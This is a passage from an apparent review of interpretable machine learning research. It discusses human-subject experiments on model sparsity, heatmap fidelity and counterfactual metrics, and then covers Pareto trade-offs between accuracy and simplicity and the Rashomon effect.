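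People took longer when a model needed more operations. Their accuracy fell as the number of operations rose, but only for decision trees, although Slack and colleagues present the result more generally in their summary. Logistic regression and the neural network had no operation counts in common, so the experiment can't separate the effect of extra operations from the effect of model type.

### Two features or eight

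Rules and trees let people skip parts that don't apply, but a linear model uses every term for every case. The apartment-price experiments by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues are the best test of whether fewer terms help. In the first experiment, everyone who had a model saw the same eight facts about each apartment and the same prediction. The researchers varied whether the model used two features or eight and whether its weights were visible. Differences between these groups must therefore come from how the researchers presented the model, not its accuracy.

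The two-feature model was

price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

For an apartment with one bathroom and 540 square feet, this gives $630,000. The eight-feature version kept these terms and added six more.

People who saw the two-feature formula were much better at predicting the model's output than the other groups (t(994) = −12.06, p < 0.001). The t value compares the size of a difference with the random variation in the data, and the number in brackets reflects the sample size. A second experiment with 750 new people used prices one-tenth as high, in case New York prices had confused participants, and gave nearly the same result (t(594) = −10.41, p < 0.001).

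People who saw all eight weights were the worst at predicting the output, worse even than people who saw no weights. Showing the weights helped when there were two and hurt when there were eight. The researchers noticed this pattern only after running the two experiments, but it appeared in both. It suggests that the benefits of sparsity and visibility depend on each other, so an experiment that varies only one could be misleading.

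The small formula had another advantage in a pilot study in which people gave their own estimate for each apartment before they saw the model's. Those who had seen the two-feature formula on earlier apartments gave first estimates closer to the model's output (t(239) = −3.42, p < 0.001), apparently because they had learned the formula well enough to use it themselves.

Being better able to predict the model's output did not lead people to follow it more closely, even though doing so would have made their own estimates more accurate for ordinary apartments. The researchers found no significant difference between the visible two-feature model and the hidden eight-feature one in how far people's estimates were from the model's (t(994) = 0.67, p = 0.5). The second experiment gave the same result. A third, with 1,000 people, also measured weight of advice and again found no significant difference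 (t(819) = 1.27, p = 0.205).

These null results don't rule out small effects. The first experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of $50,000, so it could easily have missed a smaller one. The main comparison also changed both the number of features and whether people saw the weights. In the first experiment, people who saw weights strayed slightly further from the model overall (p = 0.016), which could have cancelled out a small benefit from having fewer features.

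In that experiment, people rated their confidence in the visible two-feature model 0.25 points higher, on a five-point scale, than their confidence in the hidden eight-feature one. However, they did not follow the two-feature model more closely, and the difference in confidence was not significant in the second experiment. As with satisfaction, ratings alone would have given the wrong idea of what people did.

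### Visible weights and missed mistakes

The one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms was a test of whether people would correct a clearly wrong model. The formula adds $1,050,000 for the three bathrooms and predicts a price of about $1.5 million. This table shows how showing people the weights affected their corrections in the four experiments.

| Experiment | People recruited | What was different | Effect of visible weights |
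|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1,250 | New York prices | Smaller corrections (F(1,994) = 8.81, p = 0.003) |
| Second | 750 | Prices divided by ten | Smaller corrections (t(594) = −4.16, p < 0.001) |
| Third | 1,000 | People estimated every price before they saw the model | No significant difference (t(798) = −0.19, p = 0.847) |
| Fourth, without a warning | 397 | People did not have to guess the model's output | Smaller corrections (t(393) = −3.65, p < 0.001) |
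| Fourth, with a warning | 403 | A message pointed out the unusual rooms | No significant difference (t(401) = −0.004, p = 0.996) |

The third experiment surprised the researchers, and they considered two explanations for the earlier results. One was anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number you have just seen or given. People who could predict the model well would have written down a very high price before giving their own estimate. The fourth experiment removed this step, and people who saw the model's weights still made smaller corrections, so anchoring on their own guess can't be the whole explanation.

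The other explanation was information overload, meaning that people with many numbers to read may not notice that the apartment is strange. In the fourth experiment, a message told some participants that the combination of bedrooms and bathrooms was unusual. The message led to larger corrections overall, and the disadvantage of visible weights almost disappeared for this apartment.

For a second invented apartment, with three bathrooms in only 350 square feet, the difference also became non-significant, but the evidence that it disappeared is weaker (t(394) = −1.64, p = 0.101). The fourth experiment used only the two-feature model, so people had just two weights and a constant to read. Rather than being overloaded, they may have found the high price convincing because they could see how the model calculated it. A warning would help in either case, so the experiment does not establish that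 overload was the cause.

Lage and colleagues cite a study of clinical decision support in which very detailed explanations increased trust but made people rely on the system too much. Short explanations, or none, prevented this over-reliance but reduced trust.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest hiding the weights until a user asks for them, flagging unusual cases, and having people make their own estimate first. The third experiment gives some support to the last suggestion. But they tested only lay people and one kind of model, and some participants may have thought a model that used only two of the eight facts they saw was too crude. Visible weights also have uses that the experiments did not measure. For example, the researchers designed the unusual apartments by looking at the formula and noticing how much it added for each bathroom.

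### Larger models and tables

Some earlier studies appear to show that people can prefer larger models. Huysmans and colleagues, in *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule* (2011), compared ways of presenting a classifier. According to Piltaver and colleagues, the participants were business students who had never used any of the formats. They classified cases, checked statements about a classifier, and judged whether two classifiers were equivalent. They did best with decision tables in which exactly one entry fits each case. Lage and colleagues add that the study used credit scoring, and that people preferred the tables and were more accurate with them.

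A table can be much larger than a tree that makes the same decisions. The small loan tree has three tests: at least two late payments, an income of at least £45,000, and debts above £20,000. A table of every combination of answers has eight rows, while the tree has four leaves. But a loan officer needs only one row for each applicant, so the extra rows may add little work.

This result is more about format than size. Piltaver and colleagues cite the same experiment as evidence that smaller models are easier to understand. The two findings are compatible if people prefer tables to trees and also prefer small tables to large ones. Tables do not always have the advantage, since Lage and colleagues mention a 1992 study in which people preferred trees for games.

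Researchers also disagree about the findings of a 2011 survey in which Allahyari and Lavesson asked 50 students to compare pairs of models produced by three tree-learning and three rule-learning algorithms. Lage and colleagues cite it as evidence that larger models can be more interpretable, while Piltaver and colleagues cite it as evidence that complexity makes models harder to understand. Allahyari and Lavesson reported that more complex models were less understandable on at least one of their two datasets, so there may be exceptions on the other.

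The survey can't show what caused such exceptions, because the models came from different algorithms and so differed in content as well as size. A short model may have left out something the students expected to see. The survey also recorded only opinions, so it doesn't show whether anyone could use the larger models better.

A 2013 study by Kulesza and colleagues, described by Lage and colleagues, gives a clearer reason to prefer longer explanations when people need to understand a whole system. It varied the accuracy and completeness of explanations of a recommendation system, and found that completeness was important for building a correct picture of how the system worked. The study was qualitative, so it does not give a best length.

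### Which kinds of size matter

The number of steps a person has to carry out is the best-supported measure of size when the task is to work out a single decision. These steps may be the tests on one path through a tree, the concepts in a rule or the terms in a formula. Parts that a person can skip have a smaller effect. This explains why a large table can be easy to use, and why people had so much more trouble with eight weights than with two. It also gives some support to ranking the small loan tree above the loan formula for explaining one refusal.

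Total size matters more when someone has to search or judge the whole model, for example to find out which applicants it treats unusually. An auditor may need a tree with few leaves, while a loan officer may accept a larger one if most applicants pass through only a few tests. In these experiments, having fewer features did not reliably help people decide whether to trust an output, and seeing the weights sometimes made them worse at correcting errors.

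A single count is unlikely to work for every model and task. In *Human-in-the-Loop Interpretability Prior*, Lage, Ross and colleagues (2018) used people's responses directly in the search for a model instead of choosing a proxy in advance. The favoured proxy tended to differ between datasets. This method avoids guessing which count matters, but it requires new tests on people for each problem, so they designed their algorithm to keep the number of tests low.

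Another approach is to measure how much people can take in. Cohen Arbiv, Lovat and colleagues (2024), in *Optimizing Decision Trees for Enhanced Human Comprehension*, taught people rules from decision trees so that they could recognise suspected cancer cases themselves. A larger set of rules contains more knowledge but can overwhelm the learner. The researchers used the results to train a second model to predict how well people will understand a given tree, then used that model to choose trees for a new task about Crohn's disease. People understood these trees significantly better and classified more accurately.

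Recent work also examines the content of features, not just their number. *The Feature Understandability Scale for Human-Centred Explainable AI* (2025) provides a questionnaire to measure how well people understand individual features in tabular data. A designer could use these ratings to set a separate sparsity penalty for each feature. But the ratings are self-reported, and people may overestimate how well they understand a familiar-sounding feature. Forward simulation could test whether models built from highly rated features are easier for people to predict.

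## Experiments on whether fidelity and counterfactual scores match human results

The experiments on size changed how much people had to read or work out. Testing whether fidelity helps people requires changing an explanation's accuracy while keeping its length and appearance the same. This is hard with a real model because nobody knows the correct explanation. Baer and colleagues avoided the problem by inventing both the model and its explanations.

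### Heatmaps that point to the wrong place

Each of their 200 participants saw a series of line charts and predicted whether an AI system would put each one in class A or class B. Every line was a 200-point random walk, which drifts up and down by chance. The researchers added a peak for class A or a valley for class B to a 30-point stretch of the line. The random part of the line had peaks and valleys of similar size, so participants could not easily tell which one counted. A heatmap highlighted the stretch that determined the class, but participants had to discover for themselves that they should look for a peak or a valley there.

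The researchers varied fidelity by sliding the highlighted stretch sideways. One group saw heatmaps that covered exactly the right stretch, while the other three saw heatmaps that overlapped it by 85%, 70% or 55% but otherwise looked the same. Participants practised on 20 charts, seeing the system's answer after each prediction, and then predicted 20 more without feedback. The heatmap stayed visible throughout, and random guessing would give 50% accuracy.

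In earlier experiments that Baer and colleagues review, wrong explanations made people less accurate at tasks such as identifying birds. But those experiments compared correct explanations only with deliberately wrong ones, and people could often spot the errors from their own knowledge. The experiments also measured how well people did a task with the AI's help, which depends on trust as well as understanding.

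### An apparent threshold

| Overlap with the right stretch | People | Average accuracy | Standard deviation | People who named the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 0.690 | 0.237 | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | 0.625 | 0.179 | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | 0.544 | 0.131 | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | 0.525 | 0.125 | 2 |

Baer and colleagues treated a 0.10 drop in accuracy, or two more mistakes in 20 predictions, as large enough to matter. For each comparison, they tested whether accuracy fell and whether they could rule out a drop of 0.10 or more.

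Accuracy was significantly lower at 70% and 55% overlap than with exact heatmaps. It did not fall significantly between 70% and 55%, and the researchers could rule out a fall of 0.10 or more (p = 0.001). They interpret this as a threshold somewhere between 100% and 70% overlap, below which further errors make no difference.

The comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive. Accuracy was 0.066 lower at 85%, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.148 lower to 0.017 higher. The true effect could therefore be zero, or almost three extra mistakes in 20. Baer and colleagues consider differences of this size plausible between real explanation methods, so this uncertainty matters in practice.

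The evidence for a threshold is also weaker than it looks. At 70% overlap, participants were only 0.044 above chance, so a further drop of 0.10 would have taken them below it. The estimated drops from 100% to 85% overlap (0.066) and from 85% to 70% (0.081) were similar. A steady decline that stops near chance would fit these results about as well as a threshold. Either way, improving a heatmap from 55% to 70% overlap would raise its fidelity score considerably without much benefit to these participants.

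Scores also differed sharply between participants, which the averages don't show. Even with exact heatmaps, only 23 of the 51 participants got at least 16 of the 20 predictions right, and many others stayed near chance. At 70% and 55% fidelity, nobody got more than 15 right. Lower fidelity mainly reduced the number of people who could predict the system well, rather than making everyone slightly worse at it.

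Every group saw a heatmap, so the experiment can't show whether a poor heatmap is worse than none. The heatmaps with 70% overlap may have contained too little useful information, or they may have drawn attention away from the right place.

### Accurate predictions with the wrong rule

After the test, participants described the pattern they thought the system used. With exact heatmaps, 14 people correctly mentioned peaks or valleys, and 12 of them had an accuracy of at least 0.8. Of the 23 people who reached that accuracy, 9 described a wrong pattern, such as a trend, and 2 described none. People can therefore score well on forward simulation without being able to state the rule.

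Some of these people may have learned to associate certain shapes with each class without being able to describe them, since abstract lines are hard to put into words. Others may have used the heatmap successfully without having an accurate idea of the system's rule. The researchers also had to judge short answers, in which a passing mention of "peaks" could count as correct.

The opposite mismatch was more common at 85% overlap, where 17 people named the rule but only 8 of them reached an accuracy of 0.8. This is possibly because the heatmaps in the test were also slightly misplaced, so someone could know the rule and still apply it to the wrong part of the line. If so, fidelity affected both what people learned and how well they could use it.

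Some participants may have struggled with the format. Across the four groups, 23 described only the highlighted areas and never mentioned the line underneath.

### When ratings followed performance

Participants also rated the explanations on five statements. With exact heatmaps, 59% agreed that they understood how the system worked. At 70% overlap, 40% still agreed, as did 37% at 55% overlap, although average accuracy was close to guessing.

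With exact heatmaps, the correlations between the five ratings and accuracy ranged from 0.28 to 0.43. In the other groups they were mostly near zero. This may be partly because people in those groups differed little in how well they could predict the system. If everyone guessed on all 20 charts, luck would produce a standard deviation of about 0.11 in accuracy. The standard deviations in the 70% and 55% groups were 0.131 and 0.125, so most of the differences between people in these groups were probably luck, which no rating could predict. With exact heatmaps, some people had learned to predict the system and others had not, and the feedback during practice would have helped them tell whether they had.

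This can't be the whole explanation, because accuracy varied more at 85% overlap and most ratings there were still almost unrelated to it. The correlations are also imprecise, with about 50 people in each group, and Baer and colleagues treat this part of their analysis as exploratory.

They also split the group with exact heatmaps by accuracy. The ratings correlated with accuracy at 0.21 to 0.33 among people with an accuracy of at least 0.8, and at −0.15 to 0.10 among the rest. Splitting a small group by the outcome makes these figures unreliable, but they suggest that ratings are less informative about people with low accuracy, who most need a better explanation.

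Taking a test may correct some overconfidence. Shymanski and colleagues cite an experiment by Chromik and colleagues in which people rated their own understanding lower after being tested on it. Baer and colleagues collected ratings after the test, so ratings collected beforehand might have differed even more from performance.

### Image studies that compare real methods

Other researchers have checked whether explanations from existing methods help people more when their computed scores are better. In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) recruited 1,150 people to test six methods for producing heatmaps of photographs. In each of three rounds, participants studied five images with the model's output and a heatmap, then predicted the model's output for seven new images. Unlike Baer and colleagues, they hid the heatmaps during the test, because a heatmap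 might give away the answer without teaching anyone how the model works.

They scored each method as

utility = (accuracy after training with explanations) / (accuracy after training without them)

and combined the results from the three rounds. In the first task, the model told huskies from wolves by the background instead of the animal. People who had seen GradCAM heatmaps predicted its output correctly 82% of the time on average, compared with 62% for people who had seen no heatmaps, giving a utility of 1.34. In the second task, which involved leaves from two plant families, three methods helped significantly, but GradCAM was not one of them. In the third, the model often confused two species of fox, and no method helped.

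Colin and colleagues then compared utility with three fidelity metrics, including deletion and insertion. None of the metrics predicted which methods would help. In the two tasks where heatmaps were useful, the least useful methods were among the best on the deletion test. With only six methods per task, the comparison can't establish that higher fidelity makes a method less useful, but it doesn't support choosing a method by its deletion score.

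The visual similarity of the highlighted regions in the two classes was a better predictor. If a heatmap highlights the ears of both kinds of fox, people learn where to look but not which feature of the ears matters. Participants who saw exact heatmaps in the line-chart experiment had a similar difficulty, since the heatmaps showed them where to look but not what shape to look for.

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, tested whether heatmaps help people and an AI system work as a team. They showed 320 lay participants a photograph with a classifier's label and confidence, and asked whether the label was right. Some participants also saw a heatmap, and others saw three similar photographs from the training data. For everyday images, including some altered to fool the classifier, average accuracy was 72.4% without an explanation, 72.6% with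 GradCAM heatmaps and 76.1% with the similar photographs.

Another group saw heatmaps from a program that finds the most prominent object in a photograph without using the classifier. They were right 72.1% of the time, not significantly different from the GradCAM group. These heatmaps contained no information about the classifier's reasoning, so fidelity seems to have mattered little for this task. People could often recognise the object themselves and compare it with the label.

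Nguyen and colleagues also measured how well the heatmaps matched boxes that people had drawn around the objects. For GradCAM on everyday images, three such scores had correlations of 0.15 to 0.22 with team accuracy. For dog breeds, and for a second heatmap method, the correlations were between −0.12 and 0.07. These scores measure plausibility, so the results are evidence against using plausibility as a proxy for team performance, but not against using fidelity. The results also come only from photographs that the classifier had labelled correctly. The right answer was always to accept the label, so the correlations do not show whether better-placed heatmaps help people catch mistakes.

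The results for similar photographs are consistent with the review *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024), which reports that other types of explanation usually outperform saliency maps. However, when Nguyen and colleagues combined ordinary and altered photographs of dogs, people who saw similar photographs did worse than people who saw only the confidence score.

Kares, Speith and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?*, compared computed scores, participants' performance and participants' ratings in one experiment. They showed heatmaps to 166 graduates in information and communication technology. Each participant saw heatmaps from one of three methods. For each of 12 types of object, participants estimated how often an image classifier was right and predicted which of six further photographs it would classify correctly.

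| Measure | GradCAM | Guided Backpropagation | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error in estimating accuracy (percentage points) | 18.1 | 20.3 | 21.3 |
| Wrong predictions about photographs | 37% | 39% | 40% |
| Satisfaction (1 to 5) | 3.98 | 3.91 | 3.87 |
| Deletion (lower is better) | 0.127 | 0.069 | 0.128 |
| Insertion (higher is better) | 0.901 | 0.850 | 0.874 |

People made the most accurate estimates with GradCAM. Guided Backpropagation, which mostly highlights the edges of objects, scored best on four of the seven computed metrics. Satisfaction and trust did not differ significantly between the methods. The choice of method would therefore depend on whether it was based on people's estimates, the computed metrics, or satisfaction and trust. However, with all three methods, people were only slightly better than chance at predicting which photographs the classifier would get right.

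Kares and colleagues also looked for relationships within each method. As expected, better deletion scores were associated with better estimates for Guided Backpropagation and LIME. But for GradCAM and LIME, less stable heatmaps were also associated with better estimates. These relationships are based on only 12 types of object. The statistical model accounted for differences between participants but not for some objects being harder to judge than others, which could produce such relationships by chance.

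### What a controlled experiment adds

Methods that differ in fidelity also differ in other ways. Kares and colleagues displayed GradCAM over a clear copy of the photograph, LIME over a faint copy and Guided Backpropagation without a photograph behind it, although everyone also saw the original above the heatmap. The clear background may have helped the GradCAM group as much as the explanation itself. In the husky task, Colin and colleagues found that the visually simplest heatmaps were the most useful, so the visual complexity of a method's heatmaps could hide a benefit of its fidelity.

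Baer and colleagues changed only the position of the highlight, so they can attribute the fall in accuracy to fidelity. This control also means that their results apply most directly to an invented system with one simple rule and one kind of error. Real explanations may be noisy or consistently biased instead of slightly displaced.

The two kinds of result are compatible, because the heatmaps in the image studies may have differed too little in fidelity to affect people, or may all have fallen in a range where the differences don't matter. If several methods had overlaps between 55% and 70% in the line-chart task, a correlational study would probably find no relationship with performance, even though exact heatmaps would help. Nobody knows where real methods fall on this scale, because a deletion score can't be converted into a percentage of overlap.

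### Counterfactual scores and ratings

*Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (Liedeker, Ell and colleagues, 2026) compares seven computed criteria for counterfactual explanations with the opinions of 167 people. Participants rated 85 counterfactuals: 30 about whether a mushroom is edible, 30 about a person's obesity level and 25 about heart disease. Each counterfactual received about 24 sets of ratings, covering accuracy, understandability, plausibility, detail and satisfaction. The researchers averaged these into one quality score.

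| Metric | What it measures | Usually better |
|---|---|---|
| Sparsity | Number of features changed | Lower |
| Proximity | Total size of the changes | Lower |
| Closeness | Average distance from the changed case to the five nearest training cases | Lower |
| Diversity | How unrelated the changed features are to each other | Higher |
| Oracle score | Probability of the new class according to one model, multiplied by the same probability from a second model | Higher |
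| Trust score | How much nearer the changed case is to its new class than to any other | Higher |
| Completeness | Share of the importance of the top five features that belongs to the changed ones | Higher |

The trust score is

trust score = (distance to the nearest other class) / (distance to the new class)

where each distance is an average over the three nearest training cases in that class. If the refused loan applicant, after a rise in income, is 2 units from the nearest approved applicants and 6 from the nearest refused ones, the trust score is 3. Despite its name, the score does not measure anyone's trust. Completeness for the same change is 5/(5 + 2 + 10) = 0.29, where the numbers are the sizes of the applicant's Shapley values for income, debts and late payments.

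Across all 85 counterfactuals, only the trust score correlated significantly with the quality score (r = 0.307, p = 0.004). It accounted for about 9% of the variation in quality scores. The other six metrics all had correlations between −0.1 and 0.1.

Analysed separately, the three datasets gave conflicting results. For mushrooms, sparsity, proximity, closeness and diversity correlated negatively with several ratings, from −0.38 to −0.64. Liedeker and colleagues conclude that people preferred fewer and smaller changes. For obesity levels, diversity, the trust score and completeness correlated positively with ratings, from 0.37 to 0.52, which they interpret as a preference for richer explanations. They suggest that the number of output classes may matter, since the obesity model has seven and the mushroom and heart disease models have two. For heart disease, no correlation was significant.

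The direction of these preferences is uncertain. Participants answered on a scale from 1 ("Definitely Yes") to 4 ("Definitely No"), so lower numbers meant better ratings. The average for understandability was 1.87, which makes most sense on that scale, and the paper does not mention reversing the scale before calculating the correlations. If the correlations used the original numbers, people preferred more changes for mushrooms, and a higher trust score went with worse ratings. Either way, the metrics behave inconsistently, because the correlation between diversity and ratings has opposite signs for mushrooms and obesity levels.

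Combining metrics did not help much in predicting human ratings. Liedeker and colleagues tried all 127 combinations of the seven metrics with five types of predictive model. They measured R² on counterfactuals left out of training, where a negative value means the predictions are worse than giving every counterfactual the average rating. Random forests did best, but their average R² was still −0.47. For satisfaction with the heart-disease counterfactuals, one combination of three metrics reached 0.33, but this was the best of 127 combinations tested on 25 cases, so much of the result may be due to chance.

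The small number of counterfactuals also weakens the negative results. With 25 or 30 per dataset, the study had an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.5, so it could easily have missed weaker ones. A model with up to seven inputs and only 20 to 24 training cases may also predict badly even if the metrics contain useful information. The study is therefore reasonable evidence that no metric can replace ratings in general, but weak evidence that the metrics are unrelated to ratings.

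The raters were lay people who often disagreed. Without medical training, they could hardly judge whether a prediction about heart disease was accurate, which may be one reason nothing correlated with their ratings. Cardiologists might agree more with each other and with some of the metrics. All the counterfactuals also came from one method, which searches for small, plausible changes. The metrics might be better at separating these from very bad counterfactuals.

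### Which changes people would accept

The disagreement may arise partly because a change that is easy for one person is hard for another. In *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations*, Choudhury, Leicht and colleagues (2025) showed 20 people pairs of counterfactuals for rejected loan applications and asked which they found more acceptable. People chose the one with the smaller total change about 64% of the time and the sparser one about 69% of the time. Random choices would give 50%, so both metrics partly predicted preferences, at least for these 20 pairs.

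The researchers had also tried to allow for difficulty with a weighted measure:

weighted proximity = Σᵢ wᵢ |xᵢ − x′ᵢ| / rangeᵢ

Here wᵢ is how hard feature i is to change. Suppose incomes span a range of £100,000 and late payments range from 0 to 10. The refused applicant from the earlier examples could be approved with £15,000 more income, a distance of 0.15, or with no late payments instead of three, a distance of 0.30. Without weights, the higher income is the smaller change. If the applicant finds income three times as hard to change as late payments, the weighted distance for income rises to 0.45, and having no late payments becomes the better option.

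When the researchers set the weights themselves, participants chose the option with the lower weighted distance only 36% of the time. They disagreed with the weights and with each other. For example, one would rather move from a private to a government job than ask for a smaller loan, while others ranked the loan amount as easiest to change.

In a second study with 41 participants, Choudhury and colleagues developed a model that accounts for each person's weights and the largest changes they would accept. It predicted preferences with 84% accuracy, but it requires information about each person's preferences first, so it is not a purely computed criterion.

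### Predicting ratings and predicting performance

Liedeker et al. and Choudhury et al. compared metrics with people's opinions, whereas the heatmap studies compared them mainly with people's performance. How much a mismatch with opinions counts against a metric depends on what the explanation is for. A rejected applicant has to decide which change to attempt, so their preference between two counterfactuals is directly relevant. If the aim is to understand a model, ratings are a doubtful standard. Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) argue in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* that most explanations increase satisfaction whatever their quality. If so, a metric that correctly gave empty explanations low scores would disagree with the ratings.

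A metric's failure to predict performance is more serious if researchers use the metric as a proxy for understanding. Fidelity metrics failed to predict performance in the study by Colin and colleagues, and mostly failed in the study by Kares and colleagues. Liedeker and colleagues did not ask anyone to predict a model's output, so their study did not put the seven counterfactual metrics to a comparable test.

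Testing whether these scores match human results is feasible. Choudhury and colleagues cite two experiments by Warren and colleagues, with more than 330 participants, in which counterfactuals made people's predictions more accurate than causal explanations or no explanation did. Baer and colleagues suggest extending their approach to sparsity and counterfactuals. Researchers could, for instance, vary the number of features each counterfactual changes while keeping the model and layout the same, and measure how well people predict the model's decisions.

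## Trade-offs between criteria

Even if every computed criterion predicted human results perfectly, designers would still have to choose between models that do well on different criteria. Suppose a hospital wants to predict which patients will become seriously ill, and has trained these four models:

| Model | Error rate | Features used | Non-monotone features |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.18 | 12 | 5 |
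| B | 0.20 | 5 | 1 |
| C | 0.21 | 6 | 1 |
| D | 0.24 | 3 | 0 |

### Dominance and the Pareto frontier

One model dominates another if it is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. Model B dominates model C because it makes fewer errors with fewer features and has the same number of non-monotone features. Someone who cares only about these three criteria has no reason to choose C over B.

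No model dominates A, B or D, so these three form the Pareto frontier. A makes 20 fewer errors per 1,000 patients than B but uses seven more features and has four more non-monotone effects. D uses two fewer features than B and has no non-monotone effects, but it makes 40 more errors per 1,000 patients. The hospital can rule out C, but to choose among the other three it still has to decide how much each criterion matters.

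One way to decide is to add a fixed weight to the error rate for each feature, as the count penalty does. Ustun and Rudin call this weight the "price of interpretability". If the hospital ignores monotonicity, A is best when the weight is below about 0.003 (0.02/7), D is best when it is above 0.02 (0.04/2), and B is best in between.

A weighted sum of the criteria can miss reasonable options. Suppose a model E has an error rate of 0.23, four features and one non-monotone effect. No other model dominates it, but no set of weights would select it, because E beats B only if the penalty per feature is above 0.03 and beats D only if that penalty is below 0.01. *An Algorithm for Identifying Interpretable Subgroups With Elevated Treatment Effects* (2025) describes the same problem, in which a weighted sum misses every point between the two ends of a frontier that curves inward like this. A hard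 limit of four features would select E, the most accurate model within that limit.

The frontier is also less certain than it appears in the table, because the error rates, unlike the feature counts, are estimates. With 1,000 test patients, an estimated error rate near 0.20 has a standard error of about 0.013. If C's true error rate were 0.19, C would belong on the frontier.

Adding criteria tends to enlarge the frontier, because each one gives a model another way to outperform the others. For example, C would rejoin the frontier if stability were added and C were the most stable of the four. *A data-science pipeline to enable the Interpretability of Many-Objective Feature Selection* (Njoku, Abelló and Bilalli, 2023) searched for sets of features using six criteria, two of them about fairness. It notes that searches with four or more criteria typically return many non-dominated options, and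 that data scientists lack tools for choosing among them.

### Searching for the frontier

Real problems allow too many possible models to train them all. With 72 features, there are more than 10²¹ possible feature subsets. Schneider and colleagues therefore search with an evolutionary algorithm called EAGGA, which is designed to minimise the estimated error, the share of features used, the share of feature pairs that interact, and the share of features with non-monotone effects.

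Each candidate has ordinary training settings and a grouping of the features. One group contains the unused features. In every other group, features can interact only with each other, and either all of them are constrained to be monotone or none are. The constraint covers the whole group because an interaction with an unconstrained feature could reverse the direction of a monotone feature's effect.

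The algorithm starts with 100 candidates, using quick statistical checks to guess which features matter, which pairs interact and which effects are monotone. In each round, it creates ten new candidates by copying groups from one candidate to another and moving features at random. It then trains and scores the new candidates. It keeps the best 100, preferring those that no other candidate dominates and that differ most from the rest.

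Schneider and colleagues tested EAGGA on 20 yes-or-no prediction tasks, using XGBoost to train the candidate models. They compared it with XGBoost alone, a random forest, the elastic net (a linear model that combines the lasso and ridge penalties) and the explainable boosting machine (an additive model like the one for pneumonia). On average, EAGGA found a model that dominated the random forest in 81% of runs, the explainable boosting machine in 46%, XGBoost in 40% and the elastic net in 30%.

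It often lost little accuracy. On one task with 308 features, its most accurate models had an average AUC of 0.860 and used 29% of the features. XGBoost alone reached 0.864 using all 308.

The comparison favours EAGGA in some ways. Schneider and colleagues counted a feature as monotone only if the training settings guaranteed it, so every feature that ordinary XGBoost used counted as non-monotone, even if its effect was monotone. This suits a lender that needs a guarantee, but it makes XGBoost easier to dominate. The researchers also compared EAGGA's whole frontier with only the most accurate model from each rival. But the rivals each had as much computing time as EAGGA, or four times as much in total.

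One example of such a frontier comes from predicting days with high ozone levels using 72 weather features. The first five rows are a selection from EAGGA's 16 models.

| Model | AUC | Features | Interacting pairs | Non-monotone features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAGGA | 0.802 | 1 | 0% | 0 |
| EAGGA | 0.872 | 6 | 0.6% | 0 |
| EAGGA | 0.878 | 5 | 0% | 1 |
| EAGGA | 0.895 | 32 | 0% | 25 |
| EAGGA | 0.906 | 31 | 14.8% | 31 |
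| Elastic net | 0.894 | 57 | 0% | 0 |
| Explainable boosting machine | 0.902 | 72 | 0.8% | 72 |
| XGBoost | 0.915 | 72 | 100% | 72 |
| Random forest | 0.839 | 72 | 100% | 72 |

Of the four rivals, EAGGA's models dominate only the random forest. The other three remain options for someone willing to use more features. At least three of the 16 EAGGA models are also worse than another EAGGA model on every criterion where the two differ. This is probably because the algorithm selected the models by cross-validation, while the published scores come from new data. A frontier found during training therefore only approximates the frontier on new data.

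Later work applies the same idea to other models and criteria. *MOSS* (Liu, 2025) calculates the frontier between accuracy and stability for sparse rule sets. *pared* (2025) introduces software that finds non-dominated versions of the elastic net and related models and lets users explore them interactively. *Genetic Generalized Additive Models* (2026) uses evolutionary search to balance the error of additive models against a complexity penalty.

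All these searches optimise computed criteria. Schneider and colleagues accept that a model with low counts can still be complex, and they want domain experts to check the features, interactions and directions that EAGGA selects.

### Sparsity and accuracy

Criteria can conflict for different reasons. Some conflicts follow logically from the definitions, so no amount of data would remove them. Others are statistical and come from learning from a limited sample. Still others depend on the dataset, so they may be severe in one hospital's data and absent from another's.

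The conflict between sparsity and accuracy has all three causes. On the training data, the best model with up to six features logically can't be less accurate than the best with up to five, because the designer can always leave the sixth feature out. On new patients, the sixth feature may reduce accuracy, because the model can use it to fit noise. How much it helps or hurts accuracy depends on the dataset.

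The statistician Leo Breiman argued in 2001 that accuracy generally requires complex models, and called the conflict between accuracy and simplicity the Occam dilemma. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, replies that the conflict mostly disappears when outcomes are noisy. Her argument relies on another of Breiman's ideas, the Rashomon effect, which is that many different models often fit the same data about equally well. *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* (2026) gives the usual definition of the set of such models:

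Rashomon set = {f in F : L(f) ≤ L(f\*) + θ}

F is the class of models under consideration, L is the expected error, f\* is the best model in the class, and θ is how much extra error the designer will tolerate. If A were the hospital's best possible model and θ were 0.02, A and B would be in the set, but C and D would not.

Rudin's argument starts from noise, as when two patients with identical records have different outcomes and no model can predict both correctly. Noise makes complicated models generalise badly, so designers tend to use simpler classes of model, in which a larger share of the models perform about equally well. If the set of good models is large enough, it contains whole neighbourhoods of similar models. Simple functions can often approximate complicated ones closely, so some of these neighbourhoods are likely to include a simple model.

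She also gives practical evidence. From 2007 she worked on predicting fires and explosions in New York's manholes, and found that complex methods did no better than logistic regression. The simpler models also let power engineers spot problems in the data, which improved overall accuracy. Bruce Hoadley, who designed credit scores at Fair Isaac (now FICO), reported that all his models with 27 to 36 features performed equally well on test data. One of his scorecards slightly outperformed a neural network with 2,000 weights.

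Some apparent conflicts come from weak algorithms. Breiman gave decision trees an A+ for interpretability but a B for prediction. Rudin points out that he was judging trees from his own CART algorithm, which chooses one split at a time and doesn't look for the best tree overall. Modern algorithms can find accurate sparse trees in seconds or minutes, even for large datasets.

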